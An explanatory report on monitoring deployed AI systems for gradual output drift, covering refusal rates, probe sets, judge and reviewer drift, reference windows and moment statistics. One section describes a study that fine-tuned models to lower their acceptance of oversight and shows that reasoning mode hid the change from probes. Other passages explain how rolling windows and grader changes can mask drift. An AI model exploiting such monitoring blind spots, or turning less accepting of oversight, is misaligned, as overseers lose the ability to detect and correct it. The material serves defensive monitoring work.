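# Summary Statistics and Automated Flags for Noticing Slow Change in a Deployed AI System's Outputs

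## What gradual shift is and what a reviewer has to notice

Output monitoring means continually measuring what an AI system produces after its release to find out whether its behaviour has changed. Developers usually test a system before release, but under controlled conditions, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. For these reasons, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call for measurement that continues once real users arrive. They add that best practice, tested methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage.

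Some sudden changes are obvious without statistics. If an assistant answered in English yesterday and answers in Spanish today, customers will complain within the hour. Slow change is harder to notice. An assistant might decline slightly more questions each week, so that no day looks odd beside the day before, but after a few months it behaves quite differently from the system its owners approved. The usual remedy is to reduce the outputs to a few summary figures, plot them, and have software raise a notice, called a flag, when a figure crosses a preset limit. This works only as well as the choice of figures and the people reviewing them allow.

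### Outputs as a distribution

An online shop might have a support assistant, a language model that answers 10,000 customer questions a day. Nobody can read all the answers, so the monitoring team computes a score for each one, such as its length in words or a marker that equals 1 if the assistant refused to help and 0 if it did not. Xie (2026) formalizes this in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, and a function turns the interaction, together with the history before it if needed, into one number. These numbers contain far less information than the conversations, but standard statistical tools can handle them.

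The distribution of a day's scores is how often each value occurs. Answer lengths might cluster around 120 words, with a few answers of ten words and a few of 600. For the refusal marker, the share of refusals describes the whole distribution. Two days never match exactly, even when nothing has changed, because customers ask different things and the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the assistant refuses 1.8% of questions, or 180 a day on average. If the answers are independent, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 13, so days with 170 or 195 refusals are unremarkable. Real counts vary more because answers aren't fully independent. For example, one failed delivery van can lead fifty customers to ask the same question.

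To look for change, the team compares a reference window, the past outputs that count as normal, with a current window of recent outputs. The two windows will always differ somewhat by chance. A shift is a difference in the underlying distributions, which the team never sees directly. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) likewise says that, for data streams in general, observers infer the underlying state from the samples in a window, and that one-off outliers do not count as drift.

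If average refusals rise by one a day, the daily increase is invisible, because chance differences between consecutive days have a standard deviation of about 19. After 60 days the average is 240, more than four standard deviations of the daily count above its starting point, and almost any sensible comparison with the original reference window would reveal the change. This is an example of gradual shift, a change in the distribution of outputs that is spread over many observation periods, with each step small compared with ordinary variation. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives a similar formal definition, in which drift is gradual if the distribution moves by no more than a maximum amount μ over a period of length ν. For the assistant, ν could be one day and μ an amount well below the daily noise.

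### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Most research on the subject uses the term "concept drift", where "concept" means roughly the distribution at a given time. The terminology is inconsistent. For example, *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" as a term both for a sudden change and for a changed relation between inputs and correct answers.

In a sudden change, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. For example, the shop switches to a new model version on Tuesday night, and Wednesday's answers are twice as long. Outside events can also change the questions suddenly; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the effect of COVID-19 on consumer behaviour as an example.

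Slow change takes two forms, which researchers often conflate. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) uses "gradual" only for a period in which an old and a new source are both active and the new one supplies a growing share of the cases. The distribution on day t is then (1 − f) × old + f × new, where f rises from 0 to 1. A change that instead passes through intermediate stages is called "incremental". Both are gradual shift as this report uses the term, as long as the daily steps are small.

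A daily average can rise in the same way for different reasons, and the difference matters to anyone reading the answers. Suppose the average answer grows from 120 words to 150 over 30 days. Every answer could be getting about a word longer each day, or a new template that averages 150 words could be taking over another thirtieth of the traffic each day. The daily average would follow the same line in both cases. On day 15, steady lengthening would put most answers around 135 words, while the template rollout would leave one group around 120 and another around 150.

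A reviewer who samples answers during the template's rollout could spot the new kind, but only about 333 answers in 10,000 belong to it on the first day, and *Learning under Concept Drift* warns that early cases of this sort are easily mistaken for random noise. With steady lengthening, no answer ever looks out of place, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that the intermediate stages may not be statistically significant. The two forms also suggest different causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes incremental drift as a smooth change in the parameters of one data-generating process, and gradual drift as the coexistence of two processes. A staged rollout produces two coexisting processes, so a reviewer who finds two groups of answers might check the release log first.

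In recurring change, an earlier distribution comes back. Sunday's questions differ from Monday's, and questions about product returns increase every January. If the reference window contains only weekdays, every Sunday will look like a shift. Seasonal swings can also hide a real shift, such as when refusals hold steady in a month when they normally fall.

### Questions, answers and the truth

The same movement in a monitored figure can have quite different origins. Write x for a question, a for the assistant's answer and y for the correct answer. The share of answers of a given kind is then

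P(a) = Σ P(a | x) · P(x), summed over all questions x.

So the mix of answers can change because the questions change, or because the assistant treats the same questions differently.

The refusal rate can rise because the questions change. Suppose 20% of questions concern billing, and the assistant refuses 5% of billing questions and 1% of all others. The overall refusal rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, the 180 a day from before. Then the shop raises its prices, and billing questions climb by a quarter of a percentage point a day for 60 days, reaching 35% of traffic. The refusal rate is now 2.4%, or 240 a day. This is the slow rise described earlier, but the assistant has not changed. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves their relation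 to the correct labels intact.

The same curve could also appear if the questions stay the same but the assistant refuses a little more often within every topic. According to Xie, such a change in a deployed language model can come from the model, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, its tools, user feedback, or the refusal policy. Classic work on concept drift considered fewer causes, because it mostly concerned the data and its relation to the labels. It does include "label shift", a change in how common each correct answer is. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu cases rising and falling with the season. At the shop, label shift would mean that more customers really are owed a refund, and the assistant would correctly promise more refunds.

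The third possibility is that the correct answers change. The shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the documents the assistant draws on. Customers ask the same questions and the assistant gives the same replies, but the replies are now wrong. Dolin and colleagues call this "concept drift" in the narrow sense: P(y | x) changes while P(x) does not. Because the outputs have not changed, no statistic computed from them alone can detect the problem.

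### Why monitoring watches for change

Checking correctness directly would be better, but it is usually impossible. Dolin and colleagues describe correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They study clinical prediction models and deliberately exclude language models, but free-text answers are, if anything, harder to mark than diagnoses. Workshop participants consulted by Rao and colleagues reported the same shortage of labels. A customer who is told the wrong refund period may discover the error weeks later, and may complain to the bank or not complain at all. Asking customers is a poor substitute. One participant expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy customers would fill them in.

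A company can pay people to check a small sample of answers. At three minutes an answer, checking a full day's output would take 500 hours, while checking 200 answers takes ten. If 4% of answers are wrong, a daily sample of 200 will contain about eight errors, give or take three. A rise to 5% would increase the average to only ten, which is within the normal daily variation. Over a month of 6,000 checks, the same rise would be clear, with about 300 errors instead of the expected 240. Sampling can therefore measure correctness, but it takes weeks to detect a change this small, and longer if the errors are concentrated in one product.

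So software usually monitors for change, and a person works out what the change means. Dolin and colleagues distinguish two statistical tests. One checks whether the distribution of the data is the same as before deployment. The other checks whether performance has dropped by more than a user-set tolerance, and it needs labels. A team can establish that the distribution has moved and still have no evidence that the answers got worse. The extra 60 refusals might reflect a surge in billing questions, a model that has become too cautious, or an assistant that now declines questions it used to answer without knowing the answer. To tell these apart, someone has to read the answers and know what the shop did last month.

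### Does the figure move, and does anyone notice?

Monitoring therefore works only if a statistic moves when the outputs change and a person sees that movement and acts on it. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A chart can show a clear rise on a page that nobody opens, and an attentive reviewer can study an average that the change has not affected. Noticing a change also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

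The false alarm rate and the detection delay apply to both questions. The false alarm rate is how often a flag goes up when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the first flag or the first report from a reviewer. In Xie's notation, the scores follow a distribution F₀ until an unknown time κ and F₁ afterwards. The flag goes up at τ, the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a limit b. The false alarm rate describes how τ is distributed if the scores keep following F₀ indefinitely, and the detection delay is τ − κ.

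Raising the limit b reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Suppose the shop flags any day with 207 or more refusals, two standard deviations above normal. If the assistant doesn't change, this limit will produce about nine false alarms a year. A limit of 220, three standard deviations above normal, will produce fewer than one. But if refusals start to climb by one a day, the lower limit has an even chance of producing a flag by day 10, and the higher limit by day 22. Rules that accumulate evidence over many days can improve this trade-off, but no rule eliminates it.

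Reviewers can be scored in the same way. A reviewer who reports a shift in an unchanged assistant has raised a false alarm. If a flag goes up 22 days after a change but nobody reads it until day 50, the human detection delay is 50 days. Shifts that nobody reports have no delay to average, so misses need a separate count. In live traffic nobody knows when a change began (κ), so a team cannot calculate its delay from the logs alone. It can instead insert a planted shift, an artificial change of known size and date, and time how long the flags and the reviewers take to detect it.

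### Who asks for such monitoring

The EU's AI Act addresses both questions for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers to run post-market monitoring under a written plan, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight, although clear standards for "effective" are still lacking, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An amending law published in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not list Article 72 among the postponed provisions, so that article appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so it is doubtful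 how far the monitoring duty binds anyone before those rules apply. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. Stand-alone high-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so an ordinary shop's AI assistant would not normally count as high-risk. In the United States, the NIST report catalogues problems but sets no rules. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, issued a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled devices and stated that it was not guidance. The FDA asked how respondents balance human expert review against automated monitoring and what triggers a closer look.

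## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

Before a monitoring team computes any statistic, it has to decide which scores to take from each answer, which prompts to score, who or what does the grading, and which past outputs count as normal. If one of these decisions hides a change, no alarm rule can detect it.

### Turning answers into scores

Length is the easiest score to compute, and sometimes it is enough to reveal a change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked the models whether given numbers were prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning. A plot of length would have shown this change immediately, but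 not whether the answers were right. GPT-3.5's answers grew by 22% over the same period while its accuracy rose from 50% to 76%.

A refusal marker registers willingness to answer, but the refusal rate is a net figure. Suppose that over three months the assistant starts refusing 100 questions a day that it used to answer, and starts answering 100 that it used to refuse. The daily count stays at 180. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for safe deployment, has a statistic that would catch this. It sends the same requests to consecutive versions of a system and measures

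D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome version t chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. In the example D is 2%, although the refusal rate has not moved. D stays at zero if the assistant still answers but now gives different information, so *RADE* pairs it with a separate check of correctness.

Word counts record exactly how often a string appears, but they are an unreliable measure of meaning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a word list to count how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. The first list also matched passages where the model was "evaluating" its options, and Kaplan had to narrow it after seeing the data. String matching is safer for checking format rules, such as whether an output is valid JSON. In a small manual comparison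 of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found versions that added explanations when the task asked only for code, and one that wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python. Such regressions may not show up in an overall correctness score.

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use embeddings to compare two sets of answers to a prompt, one from before a change and one from after. They compute the similarity of every pair of answers within the first set and of every pair with one answer from each set, then measure how much these two collections of similarities differ. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the sets and recompute it. The method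 can detect a change of subject or advice that nobody thought to include in a word list. But Rauba and colleagues warn that finding no difference means only that none appeared in the similarities. They also assume that similarity between embeddings matches human judgements of similarity, which is doubtful for small but decisive details, since "You have 30 days to return this" and "You have 14 days to return this" probably get nearly the same embedding.

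Token probabilities are far more sensitive. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this to average out random fluctuation. Their statistic is the average, across tokens, of the absolute change in each token's mean log probability. On deliberately altered copies of five open models, it detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (one small update from further training). Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test based on exam questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The test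 is also not designed to distinguish a new system prompt from a new graphics card. A change in the statistic is a reason to look at the model's answers, but it doesn't show what customers are getting.

Grades come closest to measuring what the team cares about. A person or a judge model reads the answer and rates it against written criteria, so the monitoring can miss changes the criteria don't cover. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight judge designs. The judges detected added or altered content well, but they were little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. So if an assistant slowly stops including a warning, its grades may hold steady.

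Human checklists have gaps too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. On a pre-release version, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores hardly changed. The checklist didn't cover what the reviewers disliked, which is a good reason to keep one general question on the form.

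### Live traffic or a probe set

Scores from live traffic measure what customers receive, but they change whenever the customers change. Zhang and Esposito had this problem with the interviewing agent. Between March and May, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%. The recordings had no information about the job or the candidate, so nobody could tell how much of the change in scores came from the new mix of interviews.

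A team that labels each question by topic can remove part of the effect of a changing topic mix. It computes the current refusal rate within each topic, then averages those rates using the topic shares from the reference window. After the shop raised its prices, extra billing questions pushed the refusal rate from 1.8% to 2.4%. Reweighting would bring it back to 1.8%, suggesting that the assistant itself had not changed. This method corrects only for differences that the labels record. If billing questions shift from simple invoice requests to disputed charges, the reweighted rate will still rise.

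A probe set avoids the problem by sending the same prompts every time. *PRISM* (2026), a testing system for business chatbots, re-runs its full test suite every day against the deployed prompt and treats any newly failing test as drift. This suits sudden breakage, but for slow change the team should compare pass rates over time, because a suite of 200 tests that each pass 98% of the time will average four failures a day even when nothing is wrong.

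The greater weakness of a probe set is that it covers little. In the first version of the best-known study of this kind, Chen and colleagues asked models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that every number on the list was prime. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in default guess accounted for most of the apparent drop in accuracy.

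Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, since a model that answers "composite" 99.7% of the time will get about half of a balanced set right. Their criticism and the March result can both be correct, even though 84.0% seems too high for a model that always guesses "prime", which would also score about 50%. The two groups used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of random composites in that range have such a factor. The March version may have recognized many composites with small factors and still failed on those without them.

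The size of the fall also depended on the wording of the prompt. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4's score fell from 59.6% to 51.0%, a drop of 9 points instead of 33. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed this sensitivity to prompts among the hard problems of evaluating language models. They argued that a change in how a model responds to certain prompts is no evidence that it has lost an ability, though they never disputed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Either kind of change is a problem for a business whose software depends on the old behaviour, but if the model still has the ability, rewording a prompt might be enough to fix it.

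A probe set should therefore include cases that call for opposite answers, and several wordings of each question. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling what users ask.

### How small a change a probe set can detect

Few reports of drift state how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan tried to estimate this for what the study calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The probe set has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model turns down resources or influence its task doesn't need, and 30 on accepting oversight. Each question appears in six paraphrases. The set also includes 35 plainly harmful requests. A judge model labels each reply as aligned or not. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts, and drift is the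 percentage-point difference between their shares of aligned replies.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct answers, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

The error analysis first compared each model with itself. Every version answered every prompt twice, so any difference between the two rounds was noise. On self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. The judge model caused little of the noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came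 from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions improves precision more than improving the judge does.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would find 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, or 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, where about 95% of replies were aligned and answers varied little. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was 6.5 to 11 points. On the harmful requests, which had only 35 prompts and no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions, and paraphrases are a poor substitute for new questions because answers to them are correlated. A decline of a tenth of a point a week would take 30 weeks to reach even 3 points. Readings of the same unmodified model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points,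 so a change of hosting could be mistaken for drift.

In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, a single overall score did not detect the change caused by the fully harmful fine-tune. The combined aligned share fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The aligned share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. If the seven dimensions had equal weight and the other five had not changed, those two falls would have lowered the total by about 5 points, roughly the run's margin of error. Because Kaplan picked these two dimensions after seeing them move, the main experiments used newly written questions. Self-interest fell again, by 12 points, but the fall in oversight was too small to rely on. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue more generally for reporting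 a profile of separate traits instead of a single score. Averaging can also hide a shift confined to one segment of the traffic.

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers. With that setting on, a version trained on 75% harmful answers scored within about 1 point of the baseline on self-interest, but the same version scored 30 points lower with it off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Reading the reasoning would not have helped much to detect the drift, because the judge model rated the reasoning as aligned about as often as it did the answers.

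| Share of harmful training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An operator who later shortens or disables reasoning to save money could expose users to a change that has been present for months. Operators should therefore run a reasoning model's probe set with reasoning on and off, and track the results as two separate series. Kaplan produced the drift deliberately in two small models, so we don't know how often ordinary provider updates cause anything similar, or whether larger models hide it as well.

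### Checking the graders

Kaplan argues that a judge model doesn't have to be very good to detect drift. If its biases are the same before and after, they cancel in the comparison. That holds only while the judge stays the same, and in live monitoring the graders change too.

Zhang and Esposito measured how much this matters with human reviewers. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches. One of them, reviewer A, scored every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and took about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average then mixes two things:

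change in raw average = change in the agent + Σ (change in reviewer's share × reviewer's severity), plus sampling noise.

From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered scores by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded). Over the whole period, the adjusted score rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month while the raw score rose by only 0.002, so anyone watching the raw chart would have concluded that months of engineering work had not improved the agent.

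Subtracting a single constant for B's strictness would not have corrected the chart, because the two reviewers nearly agreed on conversation structure but differed by 1.4 standard deviations on latency, where they had to judge how long a pause is too long. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, despite being stricter elsewhere. Having reviewers overlap within each batch would let the team estimate their differences on each criterion from the same material. A simpler check in this case was to look at reviewer A's scores alone, which rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month and so support the adjusted trend. However, neither method would have shown whether both reviewers had grown more lenient together, and the changing mix of candidates may account for some of the rise. The study is a preliminary working paper about one company's agent.

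Zhang and Esposito add that "a judge version is a rater". A new version of a judge model, or a new instruction to the old one, can shift every grade at once. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial tools that write clinical notes, in which rewording the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so if answers slowly grow longer, grades could rise with no gain in quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore tests judge models for such biases separately from their accuracy.

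*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of answers, called anchors, and the current judge model re-grades one of them at regular intervals. The anchors and the human grades never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed. In tests on two real judge changes, the method correctly attributed a switch of judge version to the judge in all 60 runs, and a change to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. When the anchors and the main score trigger alarms close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the system that coincides with a judge update would need a separate check.

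Because anchors are a fixed set, they cannot show whether the judge works well on this month's questions. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend pairing them with clinicians' review of fresh cases. They propose tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge on a random sample, using a cumulative chart, which adds up small departures from an expected level. Rising disagreement could come from the judge, the monitored system or the mix of patients, so a signal should prompt a review of all three. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

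The disagreement rate should also be split by direction. In an example Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but passes all five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. A chart of total disagreement would count both kinds of error together. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so some disagreement with the judge is normal, and the team should measure how often clinicians disagree before it sets a limit.

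### Fixed or rolling reference window

A fixed reference window always covers the same period, such as the 30 days after the owners approved the system, while a rolling window moves forward to cover, say, the previous 30 days. Rolling windows are convenient because they adapt to new products and customers without anyone resetting them, but they also adapt to the change the team is looking for.

Let the unit be one standard error of the daily figure, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, and suppose the true average rises by 0.02 units a day. After t days of drift it stands at μ_t = 0.02t. Once the drift has lasted 30 days or more, the average over the previous 30 days is

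(μ_{t−1} + μ_{t−2} + … + μ_{t−30}) / 30 = μ_t − 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) / 30 = μ_t − 0.02 × 15.5.

So today's true average exceeds the reference by 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31 standard errors. The gap grows during the first 30 days of the drift. After that it no longer depends on the number of days t and stays at 0.31 while the drift continues, because the reference rises as fast as the assistant changes. In general, a daily drift of δ and a rolling window of w days lead to a constant gap of δ(w + 1)/2.

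For the shop, a standard error is about 13 refusals, so this drift raises the daily count by roughly one refusal every four days. After a year the assistant refuses about 97 more questions a day than at the start, but the daily count is still only about four above the rolling reference. If the team flags any day more than three standard errors above the reference, a reviewer could not tell the drifting assistant from an unchanged one by their flags, because the drifting one would set off slightly more than one a year and the unchanged one about one every two years.

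Comparing longer periods helps, because averaging reduces the noise. If the team compares the latest 30 days with the 30 days before them, the gap is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 units and its standard error is √(2/30), or about 0.26. That gap is 2.3 standard errors, so repeated checks are likely to raise a flag before long. But the increase is about eight refusals a day over the previous month, which a reviewer could reasonably dismiss month after month.

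Comparing each version of a system only with the one before it causes the same problem. If every update changes the outcome for 1% of requests, *RADE*'s D will be 1% each time. But if each update affects different requests, after 20 updates as many as 20% of requests could have a different outcome from the original. Comparing the latest version with the originally approved one, or with its stored answers, would show the total.

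The gap from a fixed reference keeps growing. At 0.02 units a day, it reaches three standard errors after 150 days and 7.3 after a year. But every harmless change in the traffic accumulates too. Suppose billing questions rise from 20% to 30% of traffic each January, as customers review their Christmas spending. The refusal rate becomes 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%, or 220 refusals a day. That is the three-standard-deviation limit, so about half the days in January will set off a flag even though the assistant is behaving as it did in December. A reviewer who has closed 15 such flags may well close the next one without reading any answers.

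This trade-off largely doesn't apply to a probe set, because its prompts have no season, so a fixed reference is the natural choice. For live traffic, a team with enough history can compare each month with the same month a year earlier. This removes the regular January rise, while the slow drift still produces a gap of 0.02 × 365 = 7.3 standard errors. A team without that history can use a fixed reference with reweighting by topic, plus a rolling window to catch sudden breaks. Someone will eventually want to reset the fixed reference after an approved update. If the team resets it every month without comparing the new reference with the original, it becomes a rolling window.

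## Computing variance, skewness and kurtosis, and how far to trust them

Once a team has its scores and a reference window, it needs a few statistics to summarize each window. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, reports that many companies compare the mean, median, variance, quantiles, skewness and kurtosis of two sets of data. Huyen calls this a good start but "far from sufficient", since two distributions can differ even when all these statistics match. A more immediate problem is that some of the statistics are very noisy, and the usual formulas underestimate the noise.

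### What each figure responds to

For n scores x₁ … xₙ, the mean is x̄ = Σxᵢ / n. The other three figures are built from averages of powers of the distance from the mean. Writing mᵣ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)ʳ / n,

variance = m₂

skewness = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

kurtosis = m₄ / m₂².

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3. Many programs subtract 3 from the kurtosis so that a normal distribution gets 0. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, warns that competent authors use different formulas under the same names. A team that changes its software should check that a jump in kurtosis isn't just the result of a different formula.

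Suppose five answers have 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 words. The mean is 120, the variance 200, the skewness 0 and the kurtosis 1.7. If the last answer had 240 words instead, the mean would be 140 and the variance 2,600. Skewness would rise to 1.4, because cubing preserves sign and the cube of the one large positive distance from the mean outweighs the cubes of the four smaller negative ones. Kurtosis would rise to 3.1, and the long answer would account for 97% of the sum of fourth powers.

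For a yes-or-no score such as the refusal marker, variance, skewness and kurtosis add no information beyond the refusal rate. If a share p of answers are refusals, the variance is p(1 − p), and p also determines the skewness and kurtosis. When the shop's refusal rate rises from 1.8% to 2.4%, the kurtosis falls from about 54 to 40, which reflects the same change but is harder to interpret.

Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that the only unambiguous meaning of kurtosis concerns the tails, meaning outliers in the data or a tendency to produce them. He rejects the common teaching that it measures how peaked a distribution is. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each output's distance from the mean, so distant outputs count far more than near ones. In a normal distribution, the 68% of outputs within one standard deviation of the mean contribute less than 4%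 of the kurtosis, while the 4.6% more than two standard deviations away contribute 55%. Cox is more cautious, and thinks the only safe statement is that kurtosis is whatever kurtosis measures. Westfall's reading is more useful for monitoring, but some of Cox's caution still applies, because a higher kurtosis doesn't guarantee that more outputs lie beyond any particular limit, such as 600 words. A team that cares about a limit should count the outputs beyond it.

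Skewness and kurtosis can also change and then return to their original values. In the earlier template rollout, 150-word answers replaced 120-word ones over 30 days. Suppose the lengths of each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 words. On the first day, when one answer in 30 uses the template, skewness is 0.55 and kurtosis is 4.3. On day 15, when the two groups are equal in size, skewness is 0 and kurtosis is 2.0. By day 30 both are back at their original values, although answers are now 30 words longer on average. If every answer had instead grown by a word a day, only the mean would have changed. Skewness and kurtosis can therefore help a reviewer recognize a staged rollout in progress, but they don't show how far the outputs have moved in total.

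### Sampling error, and why the usual formulas are too optimistic

For independent scores from a normal distribution, the approximate standard errors of the four figures are σ/√n for the mean (σ is the standard deviation), √(2/n) for the variance as a fraction of its value, √(6/n) for skewness and √(24/n) for kurtosis. The last column of the table below gives the same errors for an exponential distribution, in which most answers are short and a few are much longer.

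| Figure | Normal, n = 100 | Normal, n = 1,000 | Normal, n = 10,000 | Exponential, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (in standard deviations) | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Variance (relative) | 14% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skewness | 0.24 | 0.077 | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| Kurtosis | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.90 |

The standard error of kurtosis is 18 times as large for exponential data as for normal data. If the shop's answer lengths were exponential and the team set its limits at three standard errors calculated for normal data, the kurtosis chart would flag most days even with no change in the assistant.

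Statistical software makes this mistake easy. IBM's *Standard errors of skewness and kurtosis are all the same* answers an SPSS user who asked whether something was wrong because every variable had the same standard errors. They match because the usual formula uses only the sample size. VSNi's *Summary Statistics Options*, a help page for another program, gives this formula for skewness. The formula is valid for normal data, but VSNi's program applies it to any data.

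The standard error of the variance is easier to correct. For independent scores from any distribution with a finite kurtosis, the relative standard error is about √((kurtosis − 1)/n), which reduces to √(2/n) when the kurtosis is 3. The corresponding formula for the standard error of kurtosis involves eighth powers of the scores. Kolenikov (2010), in *Standard Errors for Skewness & Kurtosis*, points out that the eighth moment may not exist, and that even if it does, its estimate is unstable without a few thousand observations.

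Response lengths are far from normally distributed, and researchers disagree about what distribution they follow. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of production traffic, found that exponential distributions fit output lengths well for all but one of the workloads shown. *FineServe* (2026) models them as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the length is normally distributed. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examined 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found an average skewness of 3.1, with the longest tenth of the responses containing 36% of the total length. It argues on theoretical grounds that the share of responses longer than n tokens falls off as a power law, 1/n^α.

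Kurtosis depends heavily on the choice of distribution. It is 9 for an exponential distribution and about 114 for a log-normal one whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. For a power law with α of 4 or less, it is infinite. Real systems cut answers off at a maximum length, which keeps the kurtosis finite but makes it depend on the cutoff. Raising the maximum could double the kurtosis even though nearly every customer gets the same answer as before.

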